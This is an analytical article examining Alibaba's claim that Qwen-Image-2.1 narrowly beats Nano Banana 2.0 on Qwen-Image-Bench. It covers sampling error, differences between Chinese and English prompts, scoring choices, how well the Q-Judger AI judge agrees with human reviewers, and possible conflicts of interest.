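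Reusing a published score is normal practice, but it means Nano Banana 2.0's pictures were at least four months old when Qwen-Image-2.1 came out. Google can update its closed model at any time, so the version customers were using in September might have scored higher or lower.

The test could also have changed. Li and colleagues wrote in May that they planned to refresh the prompts as models improved. If they had done so before September, Qwen-Image-2.1 and Nano Banana 2.0 would have been tested on different prompts. There is no sign that this happened, and it would be odd for Alibaba to put two versions of a test in one comparison. The leads in the table depend on the prompts and Q-Judger having stayed the same.

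### The scores on English prompts

Li and colleagues also ran all 18 models on the English prompts. The three highest scores were:

| Model | Chinese | English | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 64.69 | 65.23 | +0.54 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 59.65 | 60.42 | +0.77 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 59.82 | 59.59 | −0.23 |

GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2.0 swap ranks in English, where GPT Image 1.5 scores higher than Qwen-Image-2.1's 60.28. If Qwen-Image-2.1 also scored 60.28 in English, it would rank third, but its lead over Nano Banana 2.0 would grow to 0.69 points.

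Qwen-Image-2.1's English score is hard to predict. Both OpenAI models did better in English and Google's did slightly worse, and GPT Image 1.5's change of 0.77 points is larger than Alibaba's reported 0.46-point lead. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, the closest relative of Qwen-Image-2.1 in the table, came fifth in both languages. A large fall in English would be surprising, but a small one would be enough to put Qwen-Image-2.1 behind Nano Banana 2.0. People who write prompts in English therefore have less reason to rely on the September ranking than those who write them in Chinese.

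### OpenAI's three models

The headline of Martindale's article describes Qwen-Image-2.1 as "competitive with OpenAI and Meta image models". Whether that is true for OpenAI depends on which of its models is being compared.

GPT Image 2 leads Qwen-Image-2.1 by 4.41 points, which is more than Qwen-Image-2.1's own lead over Seedream 4.0, the eighth-place model in May. Li and colleagues sorted the models into five tiers by score, and GPT Image 2 was the only one in the top tier. Qwen-Image-2.1 would join the second tier, which ran from 59 to 60 in May. Its lead over Google's Nano Banana 2.0 is only about 9% of the gap between Nano Banana 2.0 and GPT Image 2.

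GPT Image 2 also had the highest score on every pillar. Its lead was especially large in game design, where it scored 91.8 and the next three models scored around 80. On world knowledge, it led the second tier by about 8 points. The models were closer together on fashion styling, where 13 points separated the best from the worst.

"Competitive" is a fair word for the comparison with GPT Image 1.5, which is 0.63 points behind Qwen-Image-2.1 on Chinese prompts. But the expert ratings that Alibaba collected put GPT Image 1.5 further from Google's models than Q-Judger did. Senior reviewers rated pictures from 1 to 10 on each pillar, and the overall averages for the top five models were:

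| Model | Experts' rating (1–10) | Q-Judger's score, Chinese (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 9.10 | 64.69 |
| Nano Banana 2.0 | 8.71 | 59.82 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 8.63 | 59.45 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 7.43 | 59.65 |
| Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | 6.99 | 57.84 |

Q-Judger scored GPT Image 1.5 almost level with the two Nano Banana models, while the experts rated it more than a point below them. The experts also placed Qwen Image 2.0 Pro 1.72 points behind Nano Banana 2.0 but only 0.44 behind GPT Image 1.5. In Q-Judger's scores, the two gaps were nearly equal, at 1.98 and 1.81 points. Expert ratings of Qwen-Image-2.1 on the same scale would help check whether it really passed both models.

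GPT Image 1, the oldest of the three OpenAI models, is 6.21 points behind Qwen-Image-2.1. "Competitive" understates that lead.

### Meta

The comparison with Meta is much harder to assess. Martindale's headline does not identify a Meta model. None of the 18 models in the May results came from Meta, so any Meta score on Qwen-Image-Bench would have to date from after May. The claim could also rest on a different test, in which case Meta's result would not belong in the table above.

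Neither the Meta model nor its score is clear, so the May results neither support nor contradict the headline's claim about Meta. Qwen-Image-2.1 may well be competitive with Meta's image models, but readers can't assume it has a measured lead over them, as it does over Nano Banana 2.0.

### Google, ByteDance and Black Forest Labs

Google sells Nano Banana Pro as a heavier model than Nano Banana 2.0, but it scored slightly lower on this test, at 59.45. It beat Nano Banana 2.0 only on Quality, where it came second to GPT Image 2. Qwen-Image-2.1's reported score is higher than those of all four Google models in the table, including two from the older Imagen line. Its lead over the two Nano Banana models is small and may fall within the test's margin of error.

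Qwen-Image-2.1 leads ByteDance's Seedream models by more, between 3.06 and 4.07 points. Seedream 5.0 was nonetheless strong on Creative Generation. It scored 65.29 there in May, slightly above Qwen Image 2.0 Pro's 64.94, and was one of only a few models to score above 60 on facets such as text accuracy. It was weaker than its predecessor, Seedream 4.5, on Quality and Aesthetics.

Qwen-Image-2.1 leads Black Forest Labs' two closed FLUX 2 models by about 5 and 6 points. In all, it outscores 12 of the 13 closed models from other companies. Gen-ai.news says it matches or surpasses "several" closed models, which if anything understates its result on this one test.

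### Other models with open weights

Qwen-Image-2.1's largest leads are over other downloadable models. Li and colleagues tested four in May, and all ranked among the bottom seven. Qwen Image 2512, an update of the first Qwen-Image, scored highest of the four at 52.06. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.0 scored 50.81, the original Qwen Image 49.23 and Z.ai's GLM Image 48.19.

In May, the best downloadable model in the table was 7.76 points behind Nano Banana 2.0 and 12.63 behind GPT Image 2. Qwen-Image-2.1 leads Nano Banana 2.0 by 0.46 points and trails GPT Image 2 by 4.41, about a third of the May gap. That 8.22-point reduction is far larger than the lead over Nano Banana 2.0, and small errors in the scores would hardly affect it.

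Much of the 8.22-point rise in the best downloadable score came from Alibaba's decision to release the weights. Its closed Qwen Image 2.0 Pro had already scored 57.84 in May, 5.78 points more than Qwen Image 2512, and Qwen-Image-2.1 added another 2.44 points. Roughly 70% of the rise therefore reflects a level that Alibaba had reached earlier but offered only through its cloud service.

The Chinese technology outlet Synced (2026) announced in its headline, *拿下开源生图第一*, that Qwen-Image-2.1 had taken first place in open-source image generation. The Qwen-Image-Bench scores are consistent with that ranking, but the May results include only four downloadable models. They leave out FLUX.2 dev (the downloadable version of Black Forest Labs' model), Z-Image (another Alibaba model), and any model released between May and September.

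Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, points out that Qwen-Image and Qwen-Image-2512 remain under Apache 2.0, a more permissive licence than Qwen-Image-2.1's, and argues that they are still the practical choice for many teams even though they are weaker. A company that uses Qwen-Image-2512 to avoid negotiating a commercial licence gets a model that scores 8.22 points lower than Qwen-Image-2.1 on Alibaba's test, almost twice the gap between Qwen-Image-2.1 and GPT Image 2.

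### Strengths and weaknesses

Two models with nearly equal overall scores can be good at very different things. No breakdown of the 60.28 by pillar is available to compare with Nano Banana 2.0's, so the closest guide is Qwen Image 2.0 Pro. The following figures are for that earlier model, on Chinese prompts:

| Pillar | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2.0 | Qwen Image 2.0 Pro | Qwen's gap to Nano Banana 2.0 |
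|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 58.65 | 54.77 | 54.39 | 0.38 |
| Aesthetics | 67.53 | 61.08 | 58.67 | 2.41 |
| Alignment | 65.85 | 62.40 | 59.28 | 3.12 |
| Real-world Fidelity | 57.38 | 54.28 | 51.83 | 2.45 |
| Creative Generation | 75.23 | 67.05 | 64.94 | 2.11 |

Qwen Image 2.0 Pro was nearly level with Nano Banana 2.0 on Quality and between 2.1 and 3.1 points behind on the other four pillars. It came fifth overall despite ranking sixth or seventh on four pillars, because the Seedream models that beat it on some pillars scored below it on others.

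Li and colleagues compared Qwen Image 2.0 Pro's score on individual facets with the average of the three second-tier models, Nano Banana 2.0, GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro. It scored above that average by 11.4 points on text accuracy, 10.2 on storyboard creation, 5.3 on comic creation and 3.1 on font. It scored below it on anatomical fidelity, game design, objects and feature matching. They think its strengths come from good language understanding and its weaknesses are in the drawing itself.

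Elsewhere, the paper seems to contradict this. It lists text accuracy, font and comic creation among the facets on which Qwen Image 2.0 Pro does badly, and concludes that the model can imagine a picture but struggles to execute it precisely. Both accounts can be true if the first compares the model with its rivals and the second compares these facets with the model's best ones. Accurate text is difficult for most image models, so Qwen Image 2.0 Pro could do worse on text than on, say, art design and still write more accurately than Nano Banana 2.0 or GPT Image 1.5 typically does.

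Qwen is weak in anatomy, but all of its rivals often fail there too, since even the best model scored only 20.9 on anatomical fidelity. Game design is a more distinctive weakness, because the models ranked just above Qwen Image 2.0 Pro do it well.

Qwen-Image-2.1 may have a different profile. Its 2.44-point improvement probably came from smaller gains on several pillars. Each pillar makes up roughly a fifth of the overall score, so a single pillar would have had to rise by about 12 points to produce the whole improvement. A rise that large on any of the five would put Qwen-Image-2.1 above GPT Image 2 on that pillar, which is possible but unlikely for a model that is still 4.41 points behind overall.

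According to Cornelißen, Alibaba's model card mentions revised typography, better lighting in portraits and more faithful detail, which gives some hint of where Qwen-Image-2.1 improved. Typography was already a strength of the earlier model. Lighting belongs to Aesthetics, the pillar on which Qwen Image 2.0 Pro had its lowest rank, and fine detail belongs mostly to Quality. None of the three would obviously help with game design or with the shapes of animals and objects. It is reasonable to expect Qwen-Image-2.1 to be good at posters and comics, but a buyer who needs game screens or accurate anatomy should test it on those tasks first.

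### The Pro and Turbo versions

The May table lists Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, but the model Alibaba released for download in September is Qwen-Image-2.1, without the Pro label. Alibaba began offering Qwen-Image-2.1 Pro through its cloud service in October, as 杨 reported. If Pro is a stronger version, it would be the fairest model to compare with 2.0 Pro, and the 2.44-point gain would understate Alibaba's progress. If the two 2.1 models are the same model under different names, the comparison is already fair.

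It is also unclear which earlier model Qwen-Image-2.1 should be compared with. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro's score of 57.84 is identical to the one Xu and colleagues gave for Qwen-Image-2.0 after its extra training on human preferences. Qwen-Image-2.1 scores 2.44 points higher than that, and 5.05 points higher than the version from before that training.

In October, Alibaba released Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, a faster model with open weights. Alibaba made it by step distillation, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo, an 8-Step 7B Image Model* (2026). In this method, a "student" model learns to match the result of a "teacher" model while taking a few large steps instead of many small ones. Turbo's generator still has seven billion parameters, so it is faster only because it takes eight steps instead of 40.

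Alibaba does not seem to have published a Qwen-Image-Bench score for Turbo. Qwen's download page shows sample pictures instead, grouped under headings such as portrait photography, human poses and poster design. Developers choose such samples, so the pictures are a poor substitute for results on 1,000 fixed prompts.

Step distillation often reduces image quality somewhat, and even a small drop from the full model's score of 60.28 could lower Turbo's place in the ranking. A drop of more than 0.46 points would put Turbo behind Nano Banana 2.0, and a drop of more than 0.83 would also put it behind GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro. It would have to drop 2.44 points to fall level with Qwen Image 2.0 Pro and 8.22 to fall level with Qwen Image 2512. Turbo is therefore likely to stay ahead of the older downloadable models in the table, but the full model's score is not evidence that Turbo beats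 Google's models.

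## What a lead of 0.46 points can show

Changing about 184 marks across 1,000 pictures would produce Qwen-Image-2.1's lead over Nano Banana 2.0, if each mark weighed as much as the one for game design in the pixel-art example. Some marks weigh more, so correcting the spelling in 61 pictures would be enough, as would raising style control from Pass to Excel in 46.

The scores of the 18 models in Li and colleagues' May results span 16.5 points, and 0.46 is less than 3% of that. A lead this small can still be real. If Qwen-Image-2.1 does draw slightly better pictures, it should lead again on new prompts, in English and under other reasonable scoring rules, and people who look at the pictures should tend to agree.

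### Sampling error

The benchmark's 1,000 prompts are a sample of all the prompts its artists could have approved. With a different 1,000, both models would have scored slightly differently, and the gap between them would have changed too.

Both models got the same prompts, so the calculation can work with the difference on each one. Let *d* be Qwen-Image-2.1's score for its picture of a prompt minus Nano Banana 2.0's score for the same prompt. The lead is the average of *d* over all the prompts. Its uncertainty depends on *s*, the standard deviation of *d*, which measures how widely the differences scatter from prompt to prompt:

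standard error of the lead = s / √1,000

By the usual convention, a lead counts as statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors. Two equally good models would show a gap that large, in one direction or the other, only 5% of the time. For Alibaba's figures, this requires:

0.46 > 1.96 × s / √1,000, so s < 7.4

The lead therefore passes the test only if the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation below about 7.4 points. The table shows what other standard deviations would mean.

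| s | 95% margin of error | Chance that equal models show a gap of 0.46 or more | Prompts that would make 0.46 significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±0.31 | 0.4% | 450 |
| 7.4 | ±0.46 | 5% | 1,000 |
| 10 | ±0.62 | 15% | 1,800 |
| 15 | ±0.93 | 33% | 4,100 |
| 20 | ±1.24 | 47% | 7,300 |

Alibaba does not seem to have published *s* or the per-prompt scores needed to calculate it. The May tables give each average to two decimal places without a margin of error.

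A rough estimate is possible from the marks themselves. A model that fails on 20% of marks and excels on 30.7% scores 60.28, and with that mixture a single mark has a standard deviation of about 35 points. A picture's score averages several marks, which reduces the scatter. Prompts that are hard for one model also tend to be hard for the other, which reduces it further. If a picture's score averages *m* equally weighted, independent marks, and the two models' picture scores have a correlation of *r*, then:

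s = 35 × √(2 × (1 − r) / m)

With seven marks and a correlation of 0.5, *s* is about 13. Increasing the marks to 15 lowers it to 9, and also raising the correlation to 0.7 lowers it to 7, just under the threshold. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that the lead is borderline at best.

At *s* = 10, the lead would miss the threshold but still be weak evidence that Qwen-Image-2.1 is ahead, because equal models would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. The advantage would be hard to notice in use, though. If the differences followed a bell curve, Qwen-Image-2.1 would have the higher-scoring picture on about 52 prompts in 100.

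The threshold could also be lower than 7.4, because the calculation treats the prompts as 1,000 independent scenes, and the 500 long prompts may be expansions of the 500 short ones. If a model did equally well on both versions of a scene, the test would contain only 500 independent comparisons, and *s* would have to be below 5.2.

Other benchmarks do report this kind of uncertainty. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI models understand video, uses a method called the bootstrap to give an interval for every model and task. The method draws a new set of test items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After many rounds, the spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on the choice of items.

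Anyone could run the same bootstrap on Alibaba's comparison. Li and colleagues posted Q-Judger's weights, the prompts are public, and Qwen-Image-2.1 is free to download for research. The bootstrap would take seconds, but a tester would first have to pay Google for 1,000 pictures from Nano Banana 2.0 and run Q-Judger up to 10,000 times, five times for each of the 2,000 pictures from the two models.

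### New pictures from the same prompts

A model's score would also vary if it made new pictures for the same prompts with different seeds. An *s* calculated from one picture per prompt already includes this variation, so it need not be added to the margins in the table. The variation between seeds also sets a minimum margin, because it remains even for someone who cares only about these 1,000 prompts and can ignore the luck in choosing them.

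*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) measured this variation on a test of causal reasoning. The researchers generated every picture five times with each of ten open models, using a new seed each time. The original Qwen-Image averaged 0.837, 0.338 and 0.244 on three sets of prompts, with standard deviations between runs of 0.006, 0.010 and 0.008, or 0.6 to 1.0 points on a 100-point scale. On the third set, it led SANA 1.5 by 0.007, less than either model's standard deviation.

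Those figures don't transfer directly to Qwen-Image-Bench, because the variation in an average depends on the number of prompts and how they are scored. But the May results give an upper limit on the variation due to luck. Each model generated one set of pictures for the Chinese prompts and another for the English ones, so the change in its score combines the effect of language with the luck of two sets of pictures. Across the 18 models, these changes have a standard deviation of 0.53 points. If language had no effect on the differences between models, all of that would be luck, and luck would also give the gap between two typical models in one language a standard deviation of 0.53. The true figure is probably lower, but it could easily be a large fraction of the 0.46-point lead.

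*VANTAGE-Bench* also warns against treating variation between seeds as the whole margin of error. Its researchers ran one model three times and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on every task they measured. But all three runs used the same test items, and the researchers consider the choice of items the largest source of uncertainty. Testing Qwen-Image-2.1 with five seeds would show how stable its score of 60.28 is on Alibaba's prompts, but not how well it would do on other prompts.

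The repetition of Nano Banana 2.0's score of 59.82 doesn't settle the matter either. *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a paper about a different image model, lists the same overall score and the same five pillar scores as Alibaba's May table. Its researchers evidently copied the figures, as Alibaba probably did in September, so the three appearances of the score could all come from one set of pictures.

Q-Judger adds little variation, because Alibaba set it to give the same picture the same marks every time. Scores from judges without such settings vary more. *ReFigBench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as PowerPoint slides, had GPT-5.4 score the same 10,000 outputs three times. The averages moved by as much as 0.4 points, almost as much as Alibaba's lead. Fixed settings prevent that variation but don't make the judge more accurate, so if Q-Judger wrongly fails a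 picture, it will fail it again on every run.

### Chinese and English prompts

The overall scores of ten of the 18 models changed by more than 0.46 points between Chinese and English. FLUX 2 Pro gained the most, 1.04 points. Alibaba's two older downloadable models, Qwen Image 2512 and the original Qwen Image, each lost about 0.75. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro changed least, by 0.06.

The gap between two closely scored models can change by more than these figures, because their scores can move in opposite directions. Nano Banana 2.0 leads GPT Image 1.5 by 0.17 points in Chinese but trails it by 0.83 in English. That one-point change is more than twice the 0.46-point lead that Alibaba reported in September.

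A small change in the overall score can also result from larger category changes that offset each other. Nano Banana 2.0's small loss in English combines a fall of 2.56 points on Creative Generation with a gain of 1.55 on Aesthetics. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro's overall scores are almost identical, but it gained 1.69 on Aesthetics and lost 1.42 on Alignment. Its stability in May is therefore weak evidence that Qwen-Image-2.1's English score will be close to 60.28.

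Tongyi Lab correctly describes the ranking as "highly consistent across languages". The same five models come top in both languages, and the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean the same order. But GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2.0 swap places between the two, and Qwen-Image-2.1's reported score is as close to theirs as they are to each other.

### The value of a Pass

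The ranking of two models can depend on a Pass being worth 60 points. As an extreme example, a model with a Pass on every mark scores 60, ahead of a model with 55% Excel and 45% Fail, which scores 55. If a Pass were worth 50 points, the first model would score 50 and rank behind the second.

A much smaller difference in style can reverse a lead of 0.46 points. If all marks count equally, reducing the value of a Pass from 60 to 50 lowers a model's score by 0.1 points for every percentage point of its marks that are Passes. Qwen-Image-2.1 would then lose its lead if its share of Passes were at least 4.6 percentage points higher than Nano Banana 2.0's. If its share were at least 4.6 percentage points lower, it would lose the lead with a Pass valued at 70. Only a breakdown of both models' marks could rule out both possibilities.

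Li and colleagues prefer 60 to 50 because failures matter most to users. That reason is sensible, but it would also support 65 or 70. A lower value might be more suitable for an advertising agency that generates 20 pictures and keeps the best, because the quality of its best pictures matters more to it than the number of failures.

### Q-Judger and human ratings

All these calculations assume that Q-Judger's marks are correct. To check the marks, Li and colleagues compared Q-Judger's ranking of the 18 models with the ranking from their senior reviewers' ratings, and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.92 for the Chinese prompts.

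The published tables reproduce that figure. Spearman's method takes the difference between each model's two ranks, squares it and adds up the squares:

| Models | Difference in rank | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2.0, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, Seedream 5.0, Seedream 4.5, GLM Image | 0 | 0 |
| GPT Image 1.5, Nano Banana Pro, HunyuanImage 3.0, Qwen Image, Kling Image 2.1 | 1 | 5 |
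| Seedream 4.0, GPT Image 1, Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 2 | 12 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 3 | 9 |
| FLUX 2 Max, FLUX 2 Pro, Qwen Image 2512 | 4 | 48 |
| **Total** | | **74** |

With *n* models, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 74 / (18 × 323) = 0.92

The English scores give a sum of 96 and a correlation of 0.90, which also matches the paper.

A correlation of 0.92 is high, but it is little evidence of how well the judge ranks models with similar scores. The formula squares each difference in rank, so large differences count heavily and small ones hardly at all. If a judge swapped first with second, third with fourth and so on down to the last two, the squares would add up to only 18, and the correlation would still be 0.98.

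Comparing models two at a time is more informative. The 18 models form 153 pairs, and the reviewers reversed Q-Judger's order in 14 of them:

| Gap in Q-Judger's scores | Pairs | Reversed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 point | 13 | 4 (31%) |
| 1 to 5 points | 65 | 9 (14%) |
| Over 5 points | 75 | 1 (1%) |

The 13 closest pairs of models are 0.47 points apart on average, almost the same as Alibaba's reported lead of 0.46. People agreed with Q-Judger on nine of these pairs, compared with the six or seven expected from random guessing. Thirteen pairs are too few to estimate the rate of agreement precisely, especially since some models appear in several of them.

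One of the four reversals involves two of Qwen-Image-2.1's nearest rivals. Q-Judger rated GPT Image 1.5 above Nano Banana Pro by 0.20 points, but human reviewers rated it below Nano Banana Pro by 1.20 points on their 10-point scale, so Q-Judger's scores seem not to reflect something the reviewers cared about.

Larger leads can be wrong too. Q-Judger put FLUX 2 Max 3.27 points above Qwen Image 2512, seven times the September lead, but people rated FLUX 2 Max lower, at 4.49 against 5.45. Eight of the 14 reversals involve one of the two FLUX models, and in all eight Q-Judger put the FLUX model ahead while people put it behind. The widest reversal, 5.04 points, is between FLUX 2 Max and Imagen 4.0, but it is less serious than its size suggests because people rated the two almost equally, at 4.49 and 4.61.

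In a straight line fitted to all 18 models, each Q-Judger point corresponds to about 0.41 points on the human scale, so a lead of 0.46 predicts a human lead of only 0.19. Individual models typically fall about 0.8 points above or below the line. For a new pair of models, a 0.46-point Q-Judger lead would therefore predict which one people prefer only slightly better than a coin toss.

The two methods also disagree about where models differ most. The table shows the gap between the best and worst model on each pillar:

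| Pillar | Q-Judger (0–100, Chinese) | People (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 10.21 | 7.28 |
| Aesthetics | 17.38 | 6.88 |
| Alignment | 17.95 | 6.27 |
| Real-world Fidelity | 14.22 | 6.45 |
| Creative Generation | 30.56 | 6.32 |

Quality had the widest gap in the human reviewers' ratings but the narrowest in Q-Judger's scores. Li and colleagues argue from Q-Judger's scores that leading models have mostly converged on basic image quality, but their own reviewers' ratings don't support this. The resolution facet probably explains part of the difference. It makes up at least a third of the Quality score of any picture it applies to, and every model scored between 60 and 63 on it, so it barely separates them. The reviewers may also have let their general opinion of a picture influence all five ratings, which would make the gaps on the pillars look more alike than they should.

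The mismatch matters because differences on Creative Generation affect Q-Judger's ranking about three times as much as differences on Quality, although both pillars have the same weight. A model might have a small overall lead because it makes better posters and storyboards, while the reviewers would have emphasized unnatural skin or bad shadows more. Spearman's correlation can't show this kind of disagreement because it doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores.

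AI judges can rank models in the same order and still give them different scores. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of image translation, compared two AI judges' scores for four models with people's scores. Both judges ranked the models in the same order as people did, for a Spearman correlation of 1, but replacing one judge with the other changed a model's score by 1.25 points on average and by as much as 2.34. Some of that difference would cancel out in a comparison between models, since both judges scored all four higher than people did, but the remainder could still be larger than 0.46.

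When people and Q-Judger disagree, people aren't necessarily right. Li and colleagues don't give margins of error for the human ratings either, and a rating of general impression doesn't measure the same thing as 56 specific questions. But Alibaba uses the human ratings as evidence that Q-Judger works, and that evidence is much weaker for close pairs than for distant ones.

### What Q-Judger separates well

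The best defence of the benchmark is that it serves its main purpose well, which is to sort models into broad groups. The human and Q-Judger rankings have the same top five models, and the same order for the top seven apart from GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana Pro. Both put GPT Image 2 first by a clear margin. Of the 75 pairs of models more than 5 points apart, only one is in reverse order, the near-tie between FLUX 2 Max and Imagen 4.0.

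Qwen-Image-Bench also leaves more room for higher scores than the tests it replaces. *LLaDA-Image* warns that scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench are now so close to the maximum that small differences are hard to interpret. The best model on Qwen-Image-Bench scored 64.69 out of 100, so a future model could lead by 10 or 20 points, a difference that would be clear without a bootstrap.

The September score therefore supports some comparisons much better than others. Qwen-Image-2.1's 8.22-point lead over Qwen Image 2512 is larger than any gap that people reversed, and much larger than the margins of error above. GPT Image 2's 4.41-point lead over Qwen-Image-2.1 is also fairly secure. Qwen-Image-2.1's 2.44-point gain over Qwen Image 2.0 Pro is probably larger than sampling error, but people reversed about one in seven pairs with gaps in that range.

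Facet scores can show a developer what to work on, such as game design, whatever the model's overall rank. But they average fewer pictures, so their errors are larger. If a facet comes up in 90 pictures and the two models' marks have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro's leads of 11.4 points on text accuracy and 10.2 on storyboards would exceed that margin, but its 3.1-point lead on font would not.

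Facet scores can also depend heavily on the language of the prompts. Nano Banana 2.0 scored 26.8 for animal accuracy with Chinese prompts and 40.4 with English ones. A developer who saw only the Chinese results might try to improve how the model draws animals, when part of the problem could be how it handles Chinese prompts or chance variation in the images it generated.

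## When the developer writes the test

Luck with the prompts and seeds could have helped or hurt Qwen-Image-2.1. A bias in the test would push its score in the same direction every time, and more prompts wouldn't remove it. Alibaba wrote the prompts, trained the judge, built one of the competing models and announced the result. It could have tilted the test towards its own model at any of those stages, even without meaning to.

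Alibaba ran the September test itself, but Martindale's phrase "internal benchmarks" is only partly accurate because anyone can download the prompts and Q-Judger. This access makes it easier to check the score, but also to train a model for the test.

### The choice of criteria

Most of the people who designed the benchmark also build Alibaba's image models. Li and colleagues' benchmark paper has 38 authors, and 30 of them also co-wrote the main Qwen-Image-2.0 paper. The 38 include 21 of the 28 people who wrote Xu and colleagues' report on that model's later training, and 22 of the 30 contributors to Zhang, Li and colleagues' *Qwen-Image-VAE-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), which covers the network that compresses and restores pictures. Chenfei Wu is a corresponding author of the benchmark paper and both reports. The same team probably built Qwen-Image-2.1.

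Developers know what their model does well and may come to think those skills matter most. Alibaba has promoted its image models for their lettering, slides and comics, and the benchmark has separate facets for text accuracy, font, comics and storyboards. In May, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro beat the second-tier average on all four. If every facet applied to every picture, those four leads would have added about 0.2 points to its overall score. That is nearly half of the September lead over Nano Banana 2.0, but far smaller than the gaps between most models in the table.

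The two pillars that Li and colleagues added to the traditional three didn't favor Alibaba's own model in May. Qwen Image 2.0 Pro trailed Nano Banana 2.0 by 1.97 points on the average of the three older pillars (Quality, Aesthetics and Alignment) and by 2.28 on the average of the two added ones (Real-world Fidelity and Creative Generation). It came fifth overall, 6.85 points behind GPT Image 2, and would also have come fifth on the older pillars alone.

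Reviewers could discard prompts that didn't distinguish between models well enough, and Li and colleagues don't explain which models' pictures, if any, the reviewers used to decide. Alibaba also chooses which scores to announce. It gave no benchmark scores for Qwen-Image-3.0 in July, but it did for Qwen-Image-2.1 in September, when its model outscored Google's. If a company tends to publish only its good results, its models will look better than they are, even if every published score is accurate.

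### A Qwen judge for Qwen pictures

Q-Judger is based on Qwen3.6-27B, and Qwen-Image-2.1 uses another Qwen model, Qwen3-VL, to encode its prompts. Alibaba has done this since its first image model, which used Qwen2.5-VL. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* gives three reasons for that choice: the model had already learned to connect language with images, was still good at language, and could take images as input for editing. The image generator receives the output of the encoder's last layer, so its images depend on how the encoder represents the prompt.

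A judge and an encoder from the same family could make the same mistakes. For example, if Qwen models confuse a rare musical instrument with a more common one, Qwen-Image-2.1 would draw the common instrument when prompted for the rare one. Q-Judger might then pass that picture and fail a rival's correct one.

Li and colleagues make a similar objection to UniGenBench++, which uses Google's Gemini 2.5 as its judge. They argue that its scores "inherit the judge's systematic biases". They used human labels for Q-Judger to address this problem. The annotators weren't shown the models' names, so they couldn't use them to favour Alibaba, though some may have recognised a model's style. The labels should have corrected many of Qwen3.6's errors, but probably not those about subjects that seldom appeared in the training pictures.

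#### What tests of image judges have found

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared AI judges with a human annotator. They used Stable Diffusion 3 Medium to generate one picture for each of 100 prompts from real users, and broke the prompts into 1,810 yes/no questions, such as whether a cat in the picture is red. The annotator and the judges all answered every question.

Gemini 3 Flash's answers matched the person's 93.0% of the time, and Qwen3.5-27B's matched 91.9% of the time. Both models answered yes about as often as the person. An older Qwen model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered yes about 11 percentage points too often. It correctly identified 99% of the requirements that the pictures met but only 49% of the failures, compared with 81% to 85% of failures for the other two judges. Because the correct answer was yes for 70% of the questions, a judge that always answered yes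 would have been 70% accurate while identifying no failures.

Q-Judger is probably less lenient than Qwen3-VL-32B. Q-Judger's base model is the successor to Qwen3.5-27B, which did well in this test, and Q-Judger itself often fails pictures. Leniency alone would also be unlikely to change the ranking. If a judge missed half of all failures, a 20% failure rate would look like 10% and a 10% rate would look like 5%, so the gap between the two models would shrink but their order would stay the same.

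Ban and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to judge 11 closed models in their main ranking. Google's Nano Banana Pro came first with 0.855, just ahead of xAI's Grok Imagine with 0.849. A preference for related models could reverse that order, and the study did not test for one. Nano Banana Pro may have followed the prompts best, or the judge may have favoured it because both are Google models. Google's two Imagen models came eighth and ninth, so the judge doesn't favour everything from Google.

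Ban and colleagues also collected 1,899 human votes to check Gemini's choices between pairs of models. People preferred the same model as Gemini in every pairing, but all the models were versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so the votes can't show whether Gemini judges Google's competitors fairly.

#### Whether Q-Judger favours Qwen

The straight line that relates the 18 models' Q-Judger scores to their human ratings allows a rough test for favouritism. If Q-Judger favoured a developer, people would tend to rate that developer's models below the prediction. The table gives the average difference between actual and predicted ratings for every developer with more than one model:

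| Developer | Models | Human rating minus prediction (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | +0.98 |
| Alibaba | 3 | +0.32 |
| OpenAI | 3 | −0.11 |
| ByteDance | 3 | −0.66 |
| Black Forest Labs | 2 | −1.10 |

People rated Alibaba's models slightly higher than Q-Judger's scores predict, so there is no sign that the judge generally favours Qwen. The clearest case is Qwen Image 2512, which Q-Judger ranked twelfth and human reviewers ranked eighth, with a rating 1.13 points above the prediction. The original Qwen Image is a small exception, rated 0.45 points below its prediction.

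People rated all four Google models higher than predicted, including Nano Banana 2.0 by 1.20 points, so Q-Judger may underrate Google's models. That would matter more in September than a small preference for Qwen, because the announced lead was over a Google model. If people rated Qwen-Image-2.1 as highly relative to its Q-Judger score as they rated Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, they would place it about 0.7 points below Nano Banana 2.0.

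This evidence is weak because it covers only a few models and relies on reviewers Alibaba chose. Li and colleagues hid the models' names from the annotators who trained Q-Judger, but they don't mention doing so for these senior reviewers. If the reviewers knew the names, Google's reputation could have raised its ratings.

### Training towards a score

Li and colleagues recommend their benchmark to developers as "a trustworthy optimization signal", and they use it to suggest the next improvements to Qwen Image 2.0 Pro. Developers routinely use tests this way, but a score becomes less informative once they train a model to raise it. Ban and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same kind of reward used to train it "mainly measures how well the policy fits its training signal".

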